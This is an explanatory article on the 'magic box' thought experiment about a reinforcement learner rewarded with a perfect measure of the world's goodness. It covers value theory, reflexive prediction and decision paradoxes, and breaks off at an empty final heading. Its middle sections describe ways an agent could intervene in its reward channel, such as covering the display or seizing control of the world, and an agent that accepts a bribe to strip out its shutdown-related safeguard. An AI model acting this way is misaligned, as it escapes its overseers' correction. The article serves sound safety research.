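# The magic box thought experiment: rewarding an AI with a perfect measure of how good the universe is

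## The magic box and the agent that watches it

The magic box is a thought experiment about artificial intelligence. The box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, and a computer program receives the number and chooses actions to make that number as large as possible. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) introduced the example in the *AI Magazine* article *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*.

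Nobody can measure how good the world is, and every substitute measure has faults, which is a problem for anyone who wants an AI to improve the world. The thought experiment removes this problem by assuming a magic box that reports the world's goodness perfectly, as a number. If a program given that number would still behave badly, bad measurement cannot be the reason. The three authors argue that, under a few assumptions, a sufficiently advanced program would behave badly by interfering with the delivery of the number.

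### How reinforcement learning works

The program in the example is a reinforcement learner. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on the subject, defines reinforcement learning as learning what to do so as to maximise a numerical signal. The program that learns is the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image or a line of text, and a reward, which is a single number. It then outputs an action, such as a chess move or a voltage for the motor in a robot's arm. Nobody tells the agent which action would have been right, so it has to try actions to find out which ones bring reward. The reward may arrive many steps after the action that led to it.

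In an article for The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter trace the problem to 1933, when the pathologist William Thompson asked how a doctor with two untested treatments and a queue of patients should assign the treatments to cure the most people. The action is the choice of treatment and the reward is a cure. Giving a patient the treatment that looks worse so far may leave that patient uncured, but a doctor who never does so may never discover that the first impression was wrong. The statistician Peter Whittle recalled that the problem so exhausted Allied analysts during the Second World War that someone suggested dropping it over Germany as intellectual sabotage.

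A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action based on what it has observed. Sutton and Barto treat it as the core of the agent because the policy alone is enough to determine how the agent behaves.

A *world-model* is a hypothesis about how the agent's actions lead to observations and rewards. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a lay summary of the 2022 paper, compares the agent to a dog trying to figure out which actions lead to a treat; each world-model is like one of the dog's guesses. An agent can hold several world-models at once, trust some more than others, and drop those that its experience contradicts. The simplest reinforcement learners have no world-model and just repeat actions that earned reward before. Others, including the agent in front of the magic box, use a world-model to plan, which means comparing courses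 of action before trying any of them.

The *horizon* is the number of future steps whose reward the agent takes into account. An agent with a horizon of five considers its next five rewards and ignores any after that. A longer horizon can make it worthwhile to accept a low reward now for higher ones later.

### Why chess is a poor guide

The best-known successes of reinforcement learning are game players such as AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind built to play Go and chess. Unlike the agent with the box, they start with a model of their environment. For this reason, Cohen suggests in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, that "optimal control" might be a better name for what they do. A chess program has the rules, so it can compute exactly which position will follow any move it considers, but there are far too many possibilities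 to search through them all. The rules don't determine the opponent's next move, and DeepMind got around that by having the program play against itself. Cohen concedes that such programs are therefore not a clean example of either reinforcement learning or optimal control.

Nobody has a rule book of that sort for the real world, so an agent acting there must learn from its own observations how the world responds. A chess program's designers can write down what counts as a win, but the agent with the box has to learn from experience what its reward depends on.

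Designers use the reward to state the agent's goal. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, calls it "your way of communicating to the agent what you want achieved". The chapter recommends +1 for winning a chess game, −1 for losing and 0 for everything else, with no bonus for capturing pieces, since an agent given that bonus might learn to capture pieces and still lose. Applied to the whole world, this advice means that the reward should go up when, and only when, the world gets better. In Cohen's picture of reinforcement learning at its most ambitious, a person at a computer enters how happy they are with how the world is going, and an AI tries to improve the world by that person's standards. But the person may be misinformed, have poor judgement, or lie.

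### The box, the camera and the notation

The magic box takes the place of that person. In the interview, Cohen describes it as displaying how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be, so 1 means the world could not be better. He says he uses the box because any real attempt to report the state of the world might be flawed, and he wants to set aside the problems those flaws could cause.

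To get the number from the box into the computer, Cohen suggests pointing a camera at the box, using character recognition software to read the digits in the image, and passing the result to the agent. The agent then acts, learns how its actions change the number, and picks actions that increase it.

A little notation makes the arrangement exact. Let s_t be the state of the universe at step t, and let G(s_t) be the true value of that state, that is, how good the universe then is on the scale from 0 to 1. The display on the box is b_t. By stipulation it is always correct:

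b_t = G(s_t)

Let c_t be the camera reading, the number that comes out of the camera and the recognition software. The agent receives this number as its reward:

r_t = c_t

Having received r_t, the agent takes an action a_t, which combines with everything else going on in the world to produce the next state, s_{t+1}. Its policy is the one that makes the following quantity as large as possible, where H is the horizon:

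E[ r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + … + r_{t+H} ]

The E stands for expectation. The agent cannot be sure how things will turn out, so it averages over the possible outcomes and weights each by its probability. (Sutton and Barto use the same kind of sum and write it G_t, a symbol that has nothing to do with the true value G.)

Normally, the camera works and has a clear view of the box, so c_t = b_t. This means r_t = G(s_t), and the agent that collects the most reward also does the most good.

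Suppose the agent advises a dry farming region and has a horizon of two steps. (The changes in score are unrealistically large for a single region, to make the arithmetic easy to follow.) At step 1 the box shows 0.50, and the agent uses its world-model to compare two actions. Handing out stored grain would raise the display to 0.53 at step 2 and keep it there at step 3. Digging irrigation canals would take workers away from the fields, so the display would fall to 0.48 at step 2. At step 3 it would show 0.60 if the canals work, which has a probability of 90 per cent according to the model, and 0.50 if they silt up.

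The grain is worth 0.53 + 0.53 = 1.06. For the canals, the expected reward at step 3 is 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.59, which makes 0.48 + 0.59 = 1.07 in total. The agent chooses the canals. With a horizon of one step it would have compared 0.53 with 0.48 and handed out the grain. If the canals work, the three steps look like this:

| Step t | State s_t | Display b_t = G(s_t) | Camera reading c_t | Reward r_t | Action a_t |
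|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry fields, full grain store | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Start the canals |
| 2 | Workers digging, smaller harvest | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | Finish the canals |
| 3 | Water reaches the fields | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | (next decision) |

After step 3 the agent has reason to trust its model of canals a little more, and over many thousands of steps it could learn in detail what raises the number. The display, the camera reading and the reward agree in every row, so the agent cannot tell from this record whether the reward follows the number on the box or the number the camera sees.

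In textbook reinforcement learning, that distinction doesn't matter. Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward outside the agent because it defines the agent's task, so the agent must not be able to change it arbitrarily. That is a reasonable way to set up a mathematical problem, but in the magic box example the reward reaches the agent through a camera in a room, and the agent acts in the world that contains the room.

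The argument depends very little on using a magic box or a camera. Cohen says in the interview that one could instead send the agent economic data from a Bloomberg terminal over the internet. Gross domestic product would be a worse thing to maximise than the goodness of the world, since people care about more than GDP, but some physical system would still have to carry the figure to the agent. Cohen and Hutter write in The Conversation that the box serves to introduce concepts, and that, given their assumptions, their conclusion extends to any reinforcement learner that can intervene in its own feedback.

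### Why not tell the agent in words?

This setup may seem oddly roundabout to a newcomer. If we want a better world, why not tell the agent to make the world better?

When one of the podcast's hosts puts this question to Cohen, Cohen replies that the program has its actions, its observations and now a string of text, and he asks where that text would enter the procedure that chooses the actions. A reward has an obvious place in that procedure, because the program estimates the sum of future rewards for each course of action and takes the course with the largest sum. A sentence cannot be added up in this way. Something must first determine how well each action fulfills the sentence, and the designers did not know how to write that. Cohen says there is no clear way to do it, though people who do not program AI may assume it is easy for clever programmers. He does not think it is impossible,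 but he has seen no convincing proposal.

Chatbots do carry out typed requests, so the sentence must enter the system somewhere. In the vocabulary above, it enters as an observation. The chatbot's response depends on its policy, which came out of training. Developers first trained the system to predict human text and then, as Cohen notes of ChatGPT, to maximise a reward signal as well. The question of how words come to govern a chatbot's actions is therefore a question about its training.

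Since that interview, developers have found more direct ways to put written goals into training. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, review methods that begin with a rubric, a list of criteria in ordinary language. A judge, often another language model, scores each response on each criterion, and many of the methods then combine the scores into one reward. A rubric for medical answers might give accuracy a weight of 0.5, advice on when to see a doctor 0.3, and clarity 0.2. An accurate and clear answer that never mentions a doctor scores 1, 0 and 1, and earns 0.5 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.7. Training then shifts the model towards answers that earn more. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reports that training on rubrics of this kind clearly beats training on a judge's overall rating. Shan and Shao also point out that the wording and even the formatting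 of a criterion can change the score.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, goes further. In January 2026 it published a new "constitution", a long prose statement of the values it wants Claude to have and the reasons for them. Claude uses the document to produce training material for later models, including conversations, responses in line with those values, and rankings of possible responses. A model can imitate the sample responses, so the document can shape it without going through a reward. The company also warns that Claude's behaviour may not match the document.

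Cohen's answer is therefore partly out of date. Developers can now give an AI a written goal, but his narrower doubt still stands, since the resulting program may not do what the words say in the way their writers meant. Anthropic concedes this in its warning. Rubrics also do not replace the arrangement with the box for an agent that plans to maximise reward. A judge uses them to turn the written goal into a score, which takes the place of the number on the display. In an essay that followed the 2022 paper, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen argues that designers would do better to ask how to set up a physical protocol for giving rewards than how to find the correct reward function, because whatever they set up will have a physical form. Even a flawless judge applying the sentence "make the world better" would return G(s_t), the number already on the box,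 and that number would still have to reach the agent.

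## What the box guarantees and what it leaves unprotected

For the agent's reward to equal the true value of the universe, the display must show the true value (truth), it must be impossible to make the display show anything else (immutability), and the number must reach the agent unchanged (delivery). The magic box guarantees truth and immutability but not delivery.

A household electricity meter shows how truth and immutability can hold while delivery fails. The meter may measure consumption correctly (truth), and a seal on the casing may stop the householder from slowing it down (immutability). Delivery still fails if the clerk who copies the figure onto the bill writes down the wrong one.

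The thought experiment assumes that the box's display is true. If it is true in every state the agent can bring about, then the box's immutability follows and doesn't need to be assumed separately.

### Truth in every reachable state

Call a state reachable if some sequence of actions by the agent has a chance of leading to it. The guarantee is then:

b_t = G(s_t) for every reachable s_t

The agent cannot tamper with the display to make it show something other than the true value. If it did, its actions would lead to a state s′ in which the display differs from the true value, G(s′). But s′ would then be a reachable state, and the display is guaranteed to equal the true value in every reachable state.

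The agent can change the number only by making the world better or worse. If it takes a screwdriver to the box to make the display show 1.00, either the attempt fails or the universe really has become as good as it could be.

The box has to be right in every state the world could reach, including those that have never come up. A thermometer on a living-room wall may give the right temperature for years, until someone holds a lighter under it. A box like that could have a perfect record and still leave the agent free to tamper with it. Cohen needs the stronger guarantee when he says in Hear This Idea that an agent convinced that its reward depends entirely on the number on the box will do good things "by assumption". He adds that such an agent might seek power to make sure that everything goes well. The assumption therefore has to cover states in which an AI has taken power, where nobody has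 ever tested an instrument.

Immutability does not imply truth. An indestructible block with 0.50 cast into its face is immutable and almost always wrong. Truth and immutability together do not ensure delivery either, because the reward is the camera reading, r_t = c_t, and the guarantee does not cover c_t. Delivery also requires c_t = b_t for every reachable s_t, and nothing in the example ensures this.

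### Four attempts on the number

Suppose the canals from the farming example work, and the true value is 0.60. The agent then tries to get a reward of 1.00 without improving anything. (Assume that the attempts themselves leave the true value where it is.)

| What the agent does | Display b_t | Camera reading c_t | Guarantee at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the display with a sheet of paper marked 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | Delivery |
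| Tries to destroy the box | 0.60 | 0.60 | Immutability |
| Builds a replica that shows 1.00 and stands it in front of the box | 0.60 | 1.00 | Delivery |
| Points the camera at a screen that shows 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | Delivery |

The sheet of paper doesn't change the box. The display behind it still shows 0.60, and if the agent neglects the canals from now on, the display will fall while the reward stays at 1.00. It is harder to say whether an agent that draws on the glass with a marker pen until 0.60 looks like 0.80 has altered the display or covered it. The stipulation needs a boundary, and the natural place for it is the lit digits. Ink on the glass then belongs to the channel, as the sheet of paper does.

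Destroying the box is the only attempt at tampering that the formula rules out. The formula requires b_t to equal G(s_t) in every reachable state, and a destroyed box has no b_t, so read literally, it makes the box indestructible. A more modest reading is that the display is true whenever there is a display. The agent could then smash the box without making it display anything false, leaving the camera pointed at rubble. The agent's reward would depend on what the recognition software returns when it finds no digits, which the box does not control.

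Only the original box is magic, so a replica with the same casing and typeface carries no guarantee. If the agent has wired the replica to follow the original, it may show true numbers until the agent changes the wiring.

Turning the camera away has the same effect as the replica, and so does altering anything further along the channel, such as the recognition software, the wire or the memory cell that holds the reward. The extreme case is a device called a delusion box, which lets the agent choose its own input.

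If the magic also covered the channel, so that r_t = G(s_t) in every reachable state, an agent that maximised reward would maximise the good by definition, and the thought experiment would have nothing left to test. Ordinary engineering can only make interference with the channel harder. When one of the podcast's hosts suggests tamper-proof wires and a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks electromagnetic signals), Cohen replies that interference is already quite hard in his model, since the agent would have to take over the world. His argument therefore does not depend on the channel being easy to tamper with.

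### Where other models put the reward

Researchers often study agents whose reward is safe by construction, and it is worth asking which of the three guarantees each construction supplies.

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, studies corrigibility, the property of an agent that does not resist when authorised people change its goals or switch it off. Holtman begins with a "Platonic" reward function, which sits outside the universe, where no physical process can corrupt it. An agent with this kind of reward function does nothing to protect it, however intelligent the agent is, because nothing can threaten it. Holtman warns that this simplification has misled people. An earlier study of shutdown buttons found that its agent showed no incentive to preserve its own shutdown behaviour, and Holtman attributes part of that finding to the Platonic model.

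Once Holtman moves the reward function into the universe, the agent usually has a reason to prevent changes that would make it act differently later, because it judges possible futures by the function it has now. But a large enough reward can outweigh that reason. In one simulation, the agent runs a car factory and earns 2 points for each petrol car until people press a button to stop petrol production. Part of its reward function keeps it from lobbying to delay the button press. A creature called the Bribal Cat offers it free petrol cars in exchange for removing that part. The agent turns down an offer of four cars but accepts six.

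The magic box is only partly Platonic. Its measurement is as secure as a function outside the universe, but the result appears on an object in a room. Holtman's second model has the opposite weakness, because its reward function is physical and can change, while the sensors that count the cars work perfectly. Holtman mentions that an agent might build something that merely looks like a car to the sensor, but treats such cases as out of scope. Similar cases are the main concern with the magic box.

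Another construction has three parts: an agent, an environment and a separate goal system, which interprets the state of the environment and sends the agent its reward. The universe contains no rewards, so something has to interpret its state as one. Keeping the goal system separate also avoids the absurd case of an agent that has complete control over its own reward and could give itself the maximum for ever, much as a person might take drugs. The magic box would make an excellent interpreter, but a goal system also has to send the reward. A diagram shows this step as one arrow, which stands for the camera, the software and the wire.

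Sutton and Barto's rule that the computation of reward lies outside the agent would not stop an agent from manipulating what the box's camera sees. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* draws the boundary between agent and environment at the limit of the agent's absolute control, so even a robot's motors and sensing hardware count as part of the environment. An agent may know exactly how its reward arises and still find the task hard, as people do with a Rubik's cube. It can also influence the environment through its actions. The camera and the robot arm that holds up the sheet of paper are both outside the agent in this sense. The rule is satisfied because the agent cannot set its reward directly, but the agent can still arrange for the camera to see a 1.

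### A reading that changes what it reports

The box is part of the universe it reports on, which complicates the guarantee that its readings are true. People may act differently after reading the display, and this could change the universe's value. Let f(x) be the true value of the universe when the display shows x. A reading of x is true if f(x) = x.

Suppose people relax if the box reads 0.5 or more, making the world worth 0.3, and work if it reads less, making the world worth 0.7. Any reading of 0.5 or more is then too high, and any lower reading is too low. Even a magic box cannot guarantee a true reading in this case, because none exists.

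Correcting the display does not help either. If it shows 0.7, people relax and the right number becomes 0.3. If it then shows 0.3, they work and the right number becomes 0.7 again. The economists Grunberg and Modigliani describe the same regress in *Reflexive Prediction*. A forecaster adjusts a forecast to allow for the public's reaction and publishes it, but the public reacts to the adjusted forecast too.

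The jump at 0.5 causes the trouble. Suppose instead that f is continuous, so the value of the world never jumps as the reading varies. Define h(x) = f(x) − x. Since f stays between 0 and 1, h(0) = f(0) is at least 0, and h(1) = f(1) − 1 is at most 0. Because h is also continuous, it must equal zero somewhere from 0 to 1, by the intermediate value theorem. At that point f(x) = x, so a true reading exists. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) illustrate in *Performative Prediction*, nobody can draw a line from the left edge of a square to the right edge without touching the diagonal, unless they lift the pencil or leave the square.

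If people relax gradually, for instance, so that f(x) = 0.7 − 0.4x, the true reading is 0.5. Repeated correction starting at 0.70 converges on it, giving 0.42, 0.53, 0.49 and so on. Suppose instead that the whole change happens between readings of 0.45 and 0.55, with f falling in a straight line from 0.7 to 0.3. The true reading is still 0.5, but correction that starts at 0.70 alternates between 0.30 and 0.70 for ever and never reaches it.

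Economists reached this result by studying published forecasts. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative economic forecast changes the economy and so invalidates itself. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about election forecasts, replied that a correct public forecast exists if the outcome is bounded and responds continuously to the forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out how much the forecaster would have to know to find it, including how far the public will believe the forecast, since each degree of belief has a different correct forecast. The magic box is assumed to have this knowledge, but that doesn't guarantee that a true number exists.

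Rewarding a forecaster for accuracy would not reliably produce the true number either. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) considers reward schemes under which honest forecasting is the best strategy as long as the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. It shows that when the forecast does affect the outcome, the highest-scoring forecast can be false, even where exactly one true forecast exists. So a box that people built by rewarding accuracy could fall short of the magic one for reasons unrelated to skill.

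The 1954 result assumes that people's reactions are continuous. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some critics think social reactions rarely are, and that the result therefore rarely applies. The assumption seems safer for a whole population. If millions of people each have their own threshold for relaxing, and the thresholds are spread out, the total changes almost smoothly. But a law that takes effect when the display reaches 0.5 would reintroduce a jump. Jordan (1980) also found, in *On the predictability of economic events*, that in a model of trade under uncertainty a statistically correct forecast may not exist, even in well-behaved economies, unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

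Randomising the display partly solves this problem. Suppose that in the example with the jump, the display shows 0.49 or 0.51 with equal probability. People work after the lower reading and relax after the higher one, so the world is worth 0.7 half the time and 0.3 the other half. The average reading and the average value are both 0.50. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves a far more general result, that an algorithm can efficiently find randomised predictions that pass a large collection of statistical tests of accuracy, however abruptly people respond. It also shows that such predictions can pass every test and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. The magic box's guarantee requires every reading to be true, and each reading in the example is off by 0.21, so randomised readings are not good enough.

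More than one reading can also be true. If a reading of 0.2 spreads despair that makes the world worth 0.2, and a reading of 0.8 spreads confidence that makes it worth 0.8, the guarantee allows either. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) gives the example of an AI that forecasts a falling share price and so sets off the sales that make it fall, and warns that such a system might in effect choose among self-fulfilling forecasts. The magic box would need an extra rule, such as always showing the highest true reading. Without one, the box rather than the agent could determine most of the difference between a bad world and a good one.

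The physicist David Wolpert's work on the physical limits of inference contains a broader version of the puzzle. Whatever the laws of physics, no device inside a universe can correctly answer every question about that universe. For example, if someone asks the device whether its answer to this very question will be "no", both "yes" and "no" are wrong. The magic box has to answer only one question, and it can do so unless people's reactions to its answer would make every possible answer wrong.

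The timing in the notation already provides the simplest way to avoid the contradiction. The agent receives r_t before it acts, and its action affects s_{t+1}. If the steps are short enough, people's reactions to b_t also affect only later states. The display can then show 0.7 while people are working, 0.3 once they have read it and relaxed, and 0.7 when they are back at work, and each reading is true when it appears. This works if G scores only the present state of the universe. If G also counts the future, a reading that will make people relax lowers the true value at once, and the contradiction returns.

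## What "how good the universe is" must mean for one number to report it

Cohen assumes away the difficulty of finding out how good the world is, but the guarantee b_t = G(s_t) still requires that G exist. For a number between 0 and 1 to report G, several things must be true, all of which philosophers dispute. There must be a fact about goodness, or a standpoint that supplies one. Every universe must have a place in a single ranking, the distances between places must mean something, and the ranking must have a top. Because the agent adds its rewards together, it must also make sense to add the goodness of one moment to the goodness of the next.

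### A fact, or a standpoint that supplies one

Moral realists believe that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, the value of the universe is a fact, much like a temperature, and the box reports it. Others, most famously J. L. Mackie, hold that there are no such facts. A box that could only report objective goodness would then have nothing to display.

The thought experiment can go ahead either way, because the designers could choose a standpoint and let G be how good the universe is from it. Ideal observer theories, such as Roderick Firth's 1952 theory, equate the good with whatever a fully informed and impartial observer would approve of. Critics ask why all such observers should agree, and if they don't, somebody has to pick one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes a related family, fitting-attitude accounts,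 on which one thing is better than another when reason requires us to prefer it. Preference views drop the idealisation and measure goodness by how far people get what they actually want.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, argue that a reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences it represents. A realist would say the number represents a fact rather than preferences, but the designers would still have to settle what a reading of 0.60 represents.

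The definition of G affects what the agent does. Suppose G is the share of people who currently have what they want. In a universe of 100 people, everyone wants to live by the sea and 60 people already do, so the box shows 0.60. The agent can raise this to 0.90 by building 30 houses on the coast, or by persuading 30 people inland that they like it where they are. Persuasion may well be easier. Either way, the display is accurate, the camera works, and the agent has not interfered with the measurement. Under this definition, changing what those 30 people want is as much of an improvement as building them houses.

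Changing what people want sometimes really is an improvement. Someone who gets over a hopeless craving is probably better off, but a measure of present satisfaction gives the same score to that person and to a victim of brainwashing. The designers could count only the wants people had at the start, but this would ignore everyone who later changes their mind for good reasons. Or they could count the wants people would have if they were well informed and nobody had manipulated them. This brings back something like the ideal observer, and it requires a definition of manipulation. In Cohen's picture, a person at a computer enters how happy they are with the world. The agent could manipulate this measure even more easily, since it has only one mind to change.

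### Ranking every pair of universes

If every universe has a number for how good it is, then of any two universes, either one is better or they are equally good, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Many philosophers doubt that values can always be ranked this way. In *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, Chang (2013) describes two things as incommensurable when they "lack a common measure".

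The philosopher Joseph Raz compared a successful career as a lawyer with a successful career as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. They don't seem equally good either, because then a small improvement to the legal career would make it better than the musical one, and it doesn't seem to. The same argument works for universes. Suppose universes L and C are alike except that gifted people go into law in L and into music in C. If neither is better, the box must show the same number for both, say 0.60. A slight improvement to L raises its number to 0.61, which puts it above C. Anyone who thinks the improved L is still no better than C must conclude that no pair of numbers for L and C is right.

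The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several replies. L and C may have an exact ranking that we don't know, which would be no problem for the box because it has no such gaps in its information. Or "better" may be vague, as John Broome argues. There may then be no settled answer to whether L is better than C, just as there may be none to whether a man with thinning hair is bald. In that case, several sets of numbers would fit the facts equally well, and the last digits on the display would be arbitrary. Broome's argument relies on a principle about comparisons to which critics have offered many counterexamples.

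*The possibility of parity* (Chang 2002) proposes instead that two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Chang's example is Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, and their fields are too different for them to be exactly equal. Chang imagines a series of sculptors, starting with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before. The last is plainly worse than Mozart, and so comparable with him. Chang's premise is that a small change in one respect can't make a comparable pair incomparable. Working back along the series, Chang concludes that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too. *Parity and Comparability* (2016) objects that this premise may assume what the argument is supposed to prove.

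For the box, it matters whether Raz's example is sound, but little depends on how this dispute is resolved. Although Chang thinks that parity leaves room for a rational choice where incomparability would not, two numbers cannot stand in either relation.

Designers of real systems also face the problem of incomparable values. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that writing down a reward function rules out such values, whether or not the designer means to. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) finds the problem in the data, because developers ask people which of two answers they prefer and generally don't let them reply that the two can't be compared. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that no reward number can represent what evolved creatures strive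 for, because organisms such as grass and grasshoppers thrive in different niches and no single scale ranks them. This last argument has less force against the box, because people can have reasons to rank worlds even if evolution doesn't rank the organisms that live in them.

If the box showed a range instead, such as 0.55 to 0.65, the agent would need a new rule for choosing, since it could no longer pick the largest sum. It could refuse to choose any option that is worse than another. But a series of choices that all obey this rule can leave the agent worse off. Starting from C, it may switch to a slightly worse version of L, which is not worse than C, and from there to a slightly worse version of C. It then has reason to pay to get back to the original C, where the cycle can start again. Broome answers that choosing law over music already means choosing law over any lesser career in music,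 so the chooser should stick to the decision. An agent could follow this advice if it kept a record of its past choices.

### Distances between the numbers

Even a complete ranking would determine only which of two universes gets the larger number, not how much larger. The size of the difference matters because the agent averages over possible outcomes. For example, an agent choosing between a universe worth 0.6 for certain and an even chance of 0.3 or 0.8 would take the certain universe, because the gamble averages 0.55. If the designers squared every number on the scale, the ranking would stay the same, but the agent would take the gamble, which would now average 0.365 against 0.36 for the certain universe.

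| Scale | Certain option | Even gamble | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | (0.3 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.55 | Certain option |
| Squared | 0.36 | (0.09 + 0.64) / 2 = 0.365 | Gamble |

Squaring the box's number leaves 0 and 1 unchanged and keeps every universe in the same order. Two designers could therefore agree on the worst universe, the best one and the order of all those in between, and still build agents that choose differently. The box needs a cardinal scale, on which the distances between universes matter, rather than an ordinal scale, on which only their order matters.

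John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get one from choices between gambles. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, restate the four conditions:

- **Completeness:** for any two gambles, a person prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** preferences don't run in circles.
- **Independence:** someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip for an apple or chocolate to the same coin flip for a banana or chocolate.
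- **Continuity:** if a banana falls between an apple and chocolate in someone's preferences, some gamble on the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.

Preferences that meet these conditions can be written as numbers such that the preferred option always has the highest expected value. The only changes that always preserve this are adding a constant to all the numbers and multiplying them all by a positive constant. For example, doubling the original scale and adding 1 gives 2.2 for the certain option and 2.1 for the gamble, so the certain option is still preferred.

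Continuity also gives the display a definite meaning. If 0 is the worst universe and 1 the best, a reading of 0.6 means the present universe is as good as a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the best and a 40 per cent chance of the worst.

Critics attack the independence condition most. The economist Maurice Allais found that many people prefer a certain prize to a gamble on a larger one, but choose the larger prize when both are unlikely. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* concludes that a reward function cannot express goals that are sensitive to risk in this way.

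There is also disagreement about what the distances measure. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) distinguishes two views. The first holds that there are facts about how much better one outcome is than another, whatever anyone thinks about gambles. The second, which the paper associates with Broome, holds that "how much better" is ambiguous until a theory of gambles gives it a meaning. The second view suits the box. On the first view, it may be right to be cautious about goodness itself, in which case displaying the bare facts would make the agent too bold. Displaying square roots would make it more cautious, giving 0.77 for the certain option and 0.72 for the gamble. Someone therefore has to decide how much risk is acceptable before the box can display any number.

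### A best possible universe

The number on the box is the universe's value as a fraction of the value of the best possible universe, but there may be no best possible universe. Beckstead and Thomas note that, on the most natural reading of utilitarianism, improving a thousand lives by some amount is a thousand times as good as improving one life by that amount. Many utilitarians also count each additional good life as a gain, so for every universe there is a better one with more good lives in it. If value has no upper limit, the fraction has no meaning.

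Physics might limit how good the universe can be. If the matter and energy within reach can support only so many good lives, the best achievable universe has a finite value, even though value itself has no upper limit. But that finite value could be enormous. If 10 billion good lives exist now and 10^40 are possible, the display shows 10^−30, and software that reads two decimal places would report 0.00 for the whole of human history. A more precise display would fix the rounding but expose a worse problem, because the agent would give up the entire present world for any chance greater than 1 in 10^30 of getting the best one.

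The designers could instead compress an unlimited scale into the range from 0 to 1. If v is the number of good lives, the display could show v / (1 + v), which is 0.5 for one life, 0.99 for 99 lives and 0.999999 for a million. This keeps outcomes in the right order but changes the distances between them. An agent offered either 99 lives for certain or a 99 per cent chance of a million compares 0.99 with 0.99 × 0.999999 and takes the 99 lives. Raising the million to any larger number would not change its choice, since 0.99 times anything below 1 is less than 0.99.

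Beckstead and Thomas show that the difficulty is general. In their example, you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth 10 years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and reduces the probability by only 0.1%, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and you die that night.

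There are three possible responses. Under a timid theory, you may refuse one of the trades, however large the prize. Under a reckless theory, you must take them all. The third response is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. For anyone who maximises expected value, the theory is timid if value has an upper bound and reckless if it doesn't. Compressing value into a scale from 0 to 1 therefore makes the agent timid.

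Timidity has strange consequences for distant places. Suppose the squeezed display counts lives everywhere, and there is a far-off galaxy that the agent can't affect. The agent has two options:

- **Option B** creates 10,000 lives with a probability of 1 in 2,000, and only if the far galaxy is empty.
- **Option C** creates as many lives as you like with a probability of 1 in 2, but only if the far galaxy already has 10,000.

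Option B raises the expected reading by about 0.0005. Option C can raise it by at most 0.00005, because it works only when the display already reads 0.9999. So the agent chooses B, although C is a thousand times as likely to create any given number of lives, however large. Beckstead and Thomas construct a case of this form in which the ratio of probabilities is a trillion to one. They add that it would be absurd to call a great improvement in the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty trivial because things went well in remote galaxies long ago.

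They also argue against timidity step by step. Suppose a raffle saves 1,000 lives with probability 0.1. Changing it so that a win usually saves 10,000 lives, but saves only 999 in 1 per cent of wins, surely makes it better. Each later round again multiplies the usual prize by ten and saves one fewer life in the unlucky case. After 1,000 rounds in all, the raffle saves 10^1003 lives with probability 0.099 and otherwise nobody. If each round was an improvement, the last raffle is better than the first, yet a timid theory may imply that it isn't.

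A lower limit on the scale is harder to defend than an upper one. One might believe that extra years of happy life matter less and less, but extra years of misery don't seem to become less bad. If the scale had a floor at 0, an agent would treat further suffering as almost negligible once things were bad enough.

Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless theory ranks any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, above any guaranteed finite one. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) replies to their paradox that when decision theory gives absurd results with huge values, people may decide without it, as they did for most of history. A person can do that, but the agent in front of the box chooses by computing expected reward, so it would need some other procedure to fall back on.

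An infinite universe makes a single number harder still to define. If the universe contains infinitely many good lives, their total is infinite, and adding one more life doesn't change it. If it contains infinitely many good and bad lives, the total may depend on the order in which they are counted. For example, the running total of 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 and so on alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Taking an average per region avoids infinite totals, but then nothing the agent does in a finite region can change the average, so the display stays the same. Counting only the part of the universe that the agent can affect would restore a usable scale, but the box would then no longer report how good the whole universe is.

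### Adding up moments

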